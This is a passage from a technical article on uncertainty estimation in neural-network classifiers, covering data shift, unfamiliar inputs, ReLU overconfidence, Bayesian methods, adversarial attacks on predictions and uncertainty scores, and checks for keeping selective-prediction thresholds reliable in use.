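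The fewer errors a study had, the more easily its result could be luck. Leibig and colleagues had roughly 7,000 errors, and referral by uncertainty was clearly better than random referral even with less than 2% of photographs withheld. Joshi and Dhar also tested their network on 50 breast cancers from South Korea, where withholding 29 samples raised accuracy from 90% to 100%. However, the network made only five errors, and 29 samples chosen at random would include all five about 6% of the time. The genetic-disease classifier made only ten errors, so its result could also be luck. The vegetation classifier made 146, which was enough to establish a moderate link between uncertainty and error.

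Withholding predictions works best when the network is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong, as it often was with retinal images and most skin lesions. It works badly when two classes look alike and the network has learned to predict the more common one, as may have happened with colon and rectal cancer. Training on more examples of the rarer class might fix this.

Class imbalance can make withholding uncertain predictions look more useful than it is. In the random COVID-19 split, 65% of the test participants were uninfected. If the most certain fifth of predictions are mainly for healthy-sounding people, high accuracy in that group is weak evidence that the classifier can detect infection. The matched test set removes both the imbalance and the shortcut, since it has equal numbers of infected and uninfected people. Reporting the share of diseased cases among the predictions kept, and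 how many of those cases the classifier misses, would show whether withholding helps patients with the disease, who most need a correct answer.

A larger random test set doesn't reveal a shortcut, because it contains the same one. Coppock and colleagues recommend recording how participants were recruited, along with their symptoms and other personal details, so that researchers can match infected and uninfected people. Matching after recruitment leaves fewer people to test on. Their matched test set has 1,814 people, compared with 10,177 in the random one, so they advise planning for matching when choosing whom to recruit.

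## Shifted, unfamiliar and deliberately altered inputs

In the COVID-19 voice study, changing which people were in the test set made both uncertainty scores useless. Inputs often change more than this when a classifier is in use. Images become blurred or come from a new hospital, some inputs belong to none of the known classes, and some people alter inputs to cause errors.

### Gradual shift

Suppose the classifier from the earlier example of 1,000 predictions moves to a hospital with an older scanner, and its threshold stays the same.

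| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 300 |
| Predictions withheld | 200 | 350 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 190 |
| Errors among answers given | 40 of 800 (5%) | 110 of 650 (17%) |

The score still works as a ranking, since it flags 63% of the errors, up from 60%. But errors triple while withheld predictions rise by only three quarters, so the error rate among the predictions that are not withheld more than triples.

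Selective risk can rise even if every predicted probability is correct. If a system accepts predictions with up to a 15% chance of error, and blur raises that chance to 12% for most accepted images, selective risk rises from 5% to about 12%. It can exceed 15%, as it does in the table, only if the network is overconfident on the new images.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of methods on shifted data. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The medians and upper quartiles cover all the distorted versions.

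| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

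Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as distortion increased. Temperature scaling corrected the probabilities on clean images, but much of that correction disappeared on badly distorted ones. Ensembles held up best, and five members gave most of the benefit.

The methods ranked differently on two other datasets. Variational inference did best on rotated and displaced MNIST digits but was hard to train on larger problems, so MNIST is a poor guide to those. On advertising-click records with some features scrambled, temperature scaling (11.3) and the ensemble (10.0), which had previously led, both had a higher median calibration error than the ordinary network (9.7).

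Calibration error doesn't measure how well a method ranks its errors. But on the distorted images, the high-confidence predictions of ensembles and dropout were also more accurate than those of the other methods.

Newer tests confirm that shift harms selective prediction. In Jaeger and colleagues' comparison, corrupting the CIFAR-100 images roughly quadrupled the AURC. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer classifier on images from a hospital system outside its training data, and distorted a simple artificial dataset by increasing amounts. As the shift grew, selective classifiers' rankings fell further short of the ideal ranking, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong".

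Statistical guarantees also fail, because they assume the data has not changed. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) reports that, under a controlled shift, thresholds certified with a binomial bound exceeded their certified error limit in 11% to 30% of runs. Certifying a threshold separately for each group of inputs and using the strictest one reduced this to between 0% and 7%. But with a 10% error target, coverage fell from 62% to 2%, because each group had few calibration examples and the hardest group determined the threshold.

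### Classes the network never learned

When an input belongs to none of the training classes, any class the network predicts is wrong. Mutual information can flag such an input only if the posterior samples disagree about it. Training on animals and vehicles doesn't determine what the samples predict for a photograph of a house number, so they may disagree or may all predict the same wrong class with high confidence.

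Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, tested a five-member ensemble on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% images of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high predictive entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 images, so an entropy threshold would also discard many valid inputs. Mutual information was not systematically higher for the house numbers.

Aldomà and colleagues point to two weaknesses of mutual information: members can agree on a wrong answer, and the score can express only so much disagreement because it is capped at $\log S$. Mutual information can still rise on unfamiliar images. In the deep ensemble that Turkoglu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, it was on average 3.2 times as high on CIFAR-10 images as on familiar ones.

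Ovadia and colleagues found similar problems with text and DNA. They trained networks on ten of twenty newsgroup topics, and only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on posts about the other ten. They also trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then tested them on sequences from those classes and sixty unknown ones. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

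### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this almost always leads to high confidence far from the data.

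Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $t$. As *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) sets out, the scaled input eventually stays in one region. With two classes, the gap between the logits is then

$$z_1-z_2=gt+b$$

where $g$ and $b$ are constants. Unless $g$ is exactly zero, the gap grows without limit and the softmax pushes one class towards 100%. With $g=0.5$ and $b=1$, the top probability is 88% at $t=2$ and 99.8% at $t=10$, although the second input resembles the training data less.

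Bayesian sampling partly reduces this overconfidence. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) find that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights alone is enough to prevent arbitrarily high confidence.

A simple case shows how. Suppose the slope $g$ varies between posterior samples, following a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Far from the data, samples with a positive slope give the first class nearly 100%, and samples with a negative slope give it nearly 0%. The averaged probability therefore approaches the share of samples with a positive slope:

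$$\mu_1\to\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

The limit is 84% when $m/s$ is 1 and 99.9% when it is 3, so the network can still be very confident. Because each sample's own entropy falls to zero, mutual information and predictive entropy approach the same value, 0.44 nats in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Mutual information therefore can't flag a distant input that predictive entropy misses.

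In a later paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) address the remaining overconfidence. In an ordinary Bayesian ReLU network, the variance of the logits grows with the square of the distance from the data, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. They add a component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. As the distance increases, the ratio of mean to standard deviation shrinks to zero and the prediction approaches fifty-fifty. Their method can be added to a trained network without affecting its predictive power near the data.

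These results concern inputs at unlimited distances, but pixel values have a fixed range. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that confidence on images therefore can't become arbitrarily high. It can still be high enough to be a problem. A photograph of an unknown animal has pixel values in the same range as the training images, so correcting a network's behaviour at great distances doesn't ensure that predictions from different samples will differ for that photograph.

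Even exact Bayesian inference doesn't ensure that uncertainty rises away from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, studied infinitely wide networks, whose posterior can be computed exactly. For common architectures, the uncertainty did not reflect where the training inputs lay. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, observed behaviour consistent with this in finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Better sampling alone can't solve the problem, because the prior largely determines how samples behave where there are no data. D'Angelo and Henning also suspect a trade-off between generalising well and detecting unfamiliar inputs. One possible reason is that samples from a prior favouring functions that generalise well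 may disagree little, even about inputs far from the training data.

Bayesian methods can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores beat their non-Bayesian counterparts when networks were trained on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their new scores use average logits instead of entropy or mutual information. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, variational networks responded to unfamiliar data more consistently than ensembles did.

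Aldomà and colleagues recommend also modelling how common an input is, which the class probabilities don't measure. A score for this probably needs its own threshold. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) measured the distance between an image's internal features and the average for its predicted class. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, this distance detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.92 for a single network's entropy. Combining distance, entropy and maximum probability in one score gave 0.88, so adding distance made error detection worse. Gogulapati did not test unfamiliar images, where distance might be more useful.

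### Mutual information and altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The change to an image can be too small for a person to notice.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, proposed that altered images lie outside the set of natural images, where posterior samples should disagree. They expected entropy to be a worse detector than mutual information because entropy is also high for natural but ambiguous images. To illustrate this, they blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels gave unnatural double exposures, while blending compressed versions gave plausible but ambiguous digits. Entropy was high for both, but mutual information peaked only for the double exposures.

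They then used a dropout network to try to detect altered photographs of cats and dogs. The table gives the AUROC for separating the altered photographs from both unaltered ones and ones with random noise.

| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Predictive entropy, dropout on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small steps | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Many small steps with momentum | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
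| One step | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |

Entropy was far worse than chance at detecting the stronger attacks. Raising the probability of a wrong class also lowers the entropy, so the network was more confident about altered photographs than natural ones. Low entropy also limits mutual information, which can't exceed predictive entropy.

Smith and Gal also found regions where dropout samples are wrongly confident. They compressed MNIST digits to two numbers each, so that every point on a flat map corresponds to an image, and computed the network's uncertainty across the map. In some regions the network was very confident about meaningless images, one of which it classified as a 2. Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points removed some of these regions, probably because dropout in one network samples around a single solution. Smith and Gal did not claim that dropout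 alone is a convincing defence.

### The dispute over Bayesian networks' resistance

Several groups reported that Bayesian networks resist attacks without special training. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the published code behind such claims and found errors in all of it.

In Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs test, the program leaked information from the test batch into the network, cropped the noisy photographs wrongly and applied the softmax twice. After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, uncertainty detected altered photographs no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy. The high AUROCs in the table are therefore not reliable evidence for mutual information.

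Feng and colleagues also re-evaluated work by Carbone and others (2020) and Bortolussi and others (2022). Those papers argue theoretically that, with unlimited data, the gradients an attack follows average out to zero. Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theory, but they found that many of the zero gradients in the experiments came from numerical errors, so the attacks failed for a different reason than the one the theory gives. The table gives accuracy on altered MNIST digits.

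| Sampling method and attack | Reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, one step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, many steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, one step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference, many steps | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Feng and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout and two kinds of variational inference with ordinary networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and an ordinary network of the same design both had 99.3% accuracy on MNIST, but a many-step attack reduced this to 0.6% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 1.1% with the ordinary network.

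The next experiment mixed equal numbers of clean and altered images, withheld the predictions with the highest entropy, and averaged accuracy over all levels of coverage. If the network gets every clean image right and every altered one wrong, a perfect ranking scores 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst one 12.5%. When the attack targeted only the predictions, the three approximate methods scored 25% to 39% on MNIST, so they mostly withheld the clean images. When the attack also lowered uncertainty, they scored 18% to 27%.

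Feng and colleagues conclude that every method failed, but that is slightly too strong for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It scored 63% and 60% against the two attacks on MNIST, which is better than random, but only 48% and 41% on pictures of clothing.

Some of the favourable results elsewhere may be due to weak attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Bayesian network was significantly more robust than an ordinary one. But the attacks in that result were designed against an ordinary network, which is an easier test than an attacker with access to the Bayesian network.

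### Attacks on the uncertainty score

An attacker can also target the uncertainty score directly. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained a small variational network on MNIST digits and then showed it images of letters as well as digits. Without an attack, entropy was low for digits and high for letters. Small changes to the images could raise entropy for digits or, with more difficulty, lower it for letters, until the two groups were almost indistinguishable by entropy. Accuracy among the most certain predictions then dropped sharply at every threshold.

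Keeping the network secret offers limited protection. In a separate test on predicting wine quality, attackers who did not know the network's architecture shifted its average prediction almost as effectively as those who knew everything about it.

An attack can ruin the confidence ranking without changing any answers. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made networks less confident in their right answers and more confident in their wrong ones. They used ResNet-50 networks as stand-ins for the target, so the attacker needed only the target's predicted labels and the correct ones. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 on ImageNet. On its pixel brightness scale of 0 to 1, a change of 0.005 is about one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

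| Target and score | Unaltered | Change up to 0.0005 | Change up to 0.005 | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, maximum probability | 69.9 | 141.9 | 436.9 | 240 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s, maximum probability | 63.8 | 82.7 | 279.1 | 224 |
| MobileNetV2, maximum probability | 89.7 | 104.3 | 236.9 | 282 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout entropy | 94.5 | 104.4 | 212.6 | 282 |

With the larger change, the single ResNet-50 and the ensemble rank their errors worse than chance. The ensemble is more robust than the single network, and dropout entropy is slightly more robust than the maximum probability. MobileNetV2 is probably less affected because the stand-in networks have a different architecture. Monitoring overall accuracy would not reveal any of these attacks.

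Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. Someone who wants to harm the lender could alter the applications that the model wrongly classifies as safe so that they receive its highest confidence. The attacker needs the correct labels, which makes large attacks harder, but could get approximate labels from another accurate model.

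Training on deliberately altered inputs protects a network's predictions better than its uncertainty scores. Galil and El-Yaniv found that standard training of this kind gave no significant protection against their attack. According to *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), such training can improve accuracy under attack but make the uncertainty ranking worse, which raises the error rate among accepted predictions. The paper proposes penalising changes in both the network's predictions and its uncertainty during training.

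*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) compares several defences against an attack that lowers entropy. When the more uncertain half of the images was withheld, networks trained on a mixture of attacks were more accurate on the rest than systems that tried to counter attacks during use. But the designers of such a network have to guess which attacks it will face.

### Checks before trusting a threshold in use

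It's best to test the threshold on realistic shifts before using it. This involves holding out a whole hospital, camera or year of data, as Band and colleagues did with photographs from another country, and measuring selective risk at that exact threshold. Artificial blur can show how quickly the error rate rises, but it doesn't reproduce a change in who the patients are.

Once the system is running, it helps to monitor the share of predictions it withholds. If the threshold is expected to flag 20% of independent inputs, a day with 1,000 inputs will normally produce between 175 and 225 flags, so the 350 flags in the scanner example would stand out. An unusually low number is also a warning, because the network may have become overconfident.

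The error rate can change while the flag rate stays steady. If doctors change the definition of a disease, the same images produce the same scores and number of flags, but some answers that were correct become wrong. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) demonstrates this limit with pairs of shifts that can't be told apart without labels. In all 180 comparisons, methods that used no new labels gave the same output for both shifts in a pair.

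Estimating the error rate therefore requires new labels from time to time for a random sample of the accepted predictions. Reviewers normally see only withheld predictions, so their corrections reveal little about errors among the accepted ones.

For a single threshold fixed in advance, 59 accepted predictions with no errors are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. The sample must contain 93 predictions if one is wrong, and 124 if two are. A large rise in the error rate is easier to detect. In the scanner example, a sample of 100 answers would contain about 17 errors on average, and the chance of seeing at least 17 at the old rate of 5% is below one in ten thousand.

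Choosing a new threshold takes more labels than checking an old one. Gogulapati's procedure corrected for testing 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so even with no errors, a combination needed at least 171 accepted images to certify an error rate of at most 5%. With 250 labelled images, two of the five scores could not meet that limit at any threshold. With 1,000, the entropy threshold accepted 85% of test images, and 2% of those were misclassified. These tests used unshifted data.

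A random sample may contain almost no examples of a rare class. In the label-complexity experiments, a 90% chance of getting a usable threshold for every class required a sample large enough to contain, on average, 1.5 times the minimum number of examples of the rarest class. Deliberately labelling more examples of that class would reduce the total number of labels needed.

If anyone could gain from fooling the system, the evaluation should include an adversary who knows both the network and the uncertainty score. Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the averaged prediction with all random components switched on, and targeting uncertainty as well as accuracy. They also recommend increasing the permitted change to see whether the system eventually fails. If it never fails, the attack may be faulty, as attacks were in the studies they corrected. The evaluation should report selective risk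 at the chosen threshold along with accuracy, because an attack like Galil and El-Yaniv's leaves accuracy unchanged.
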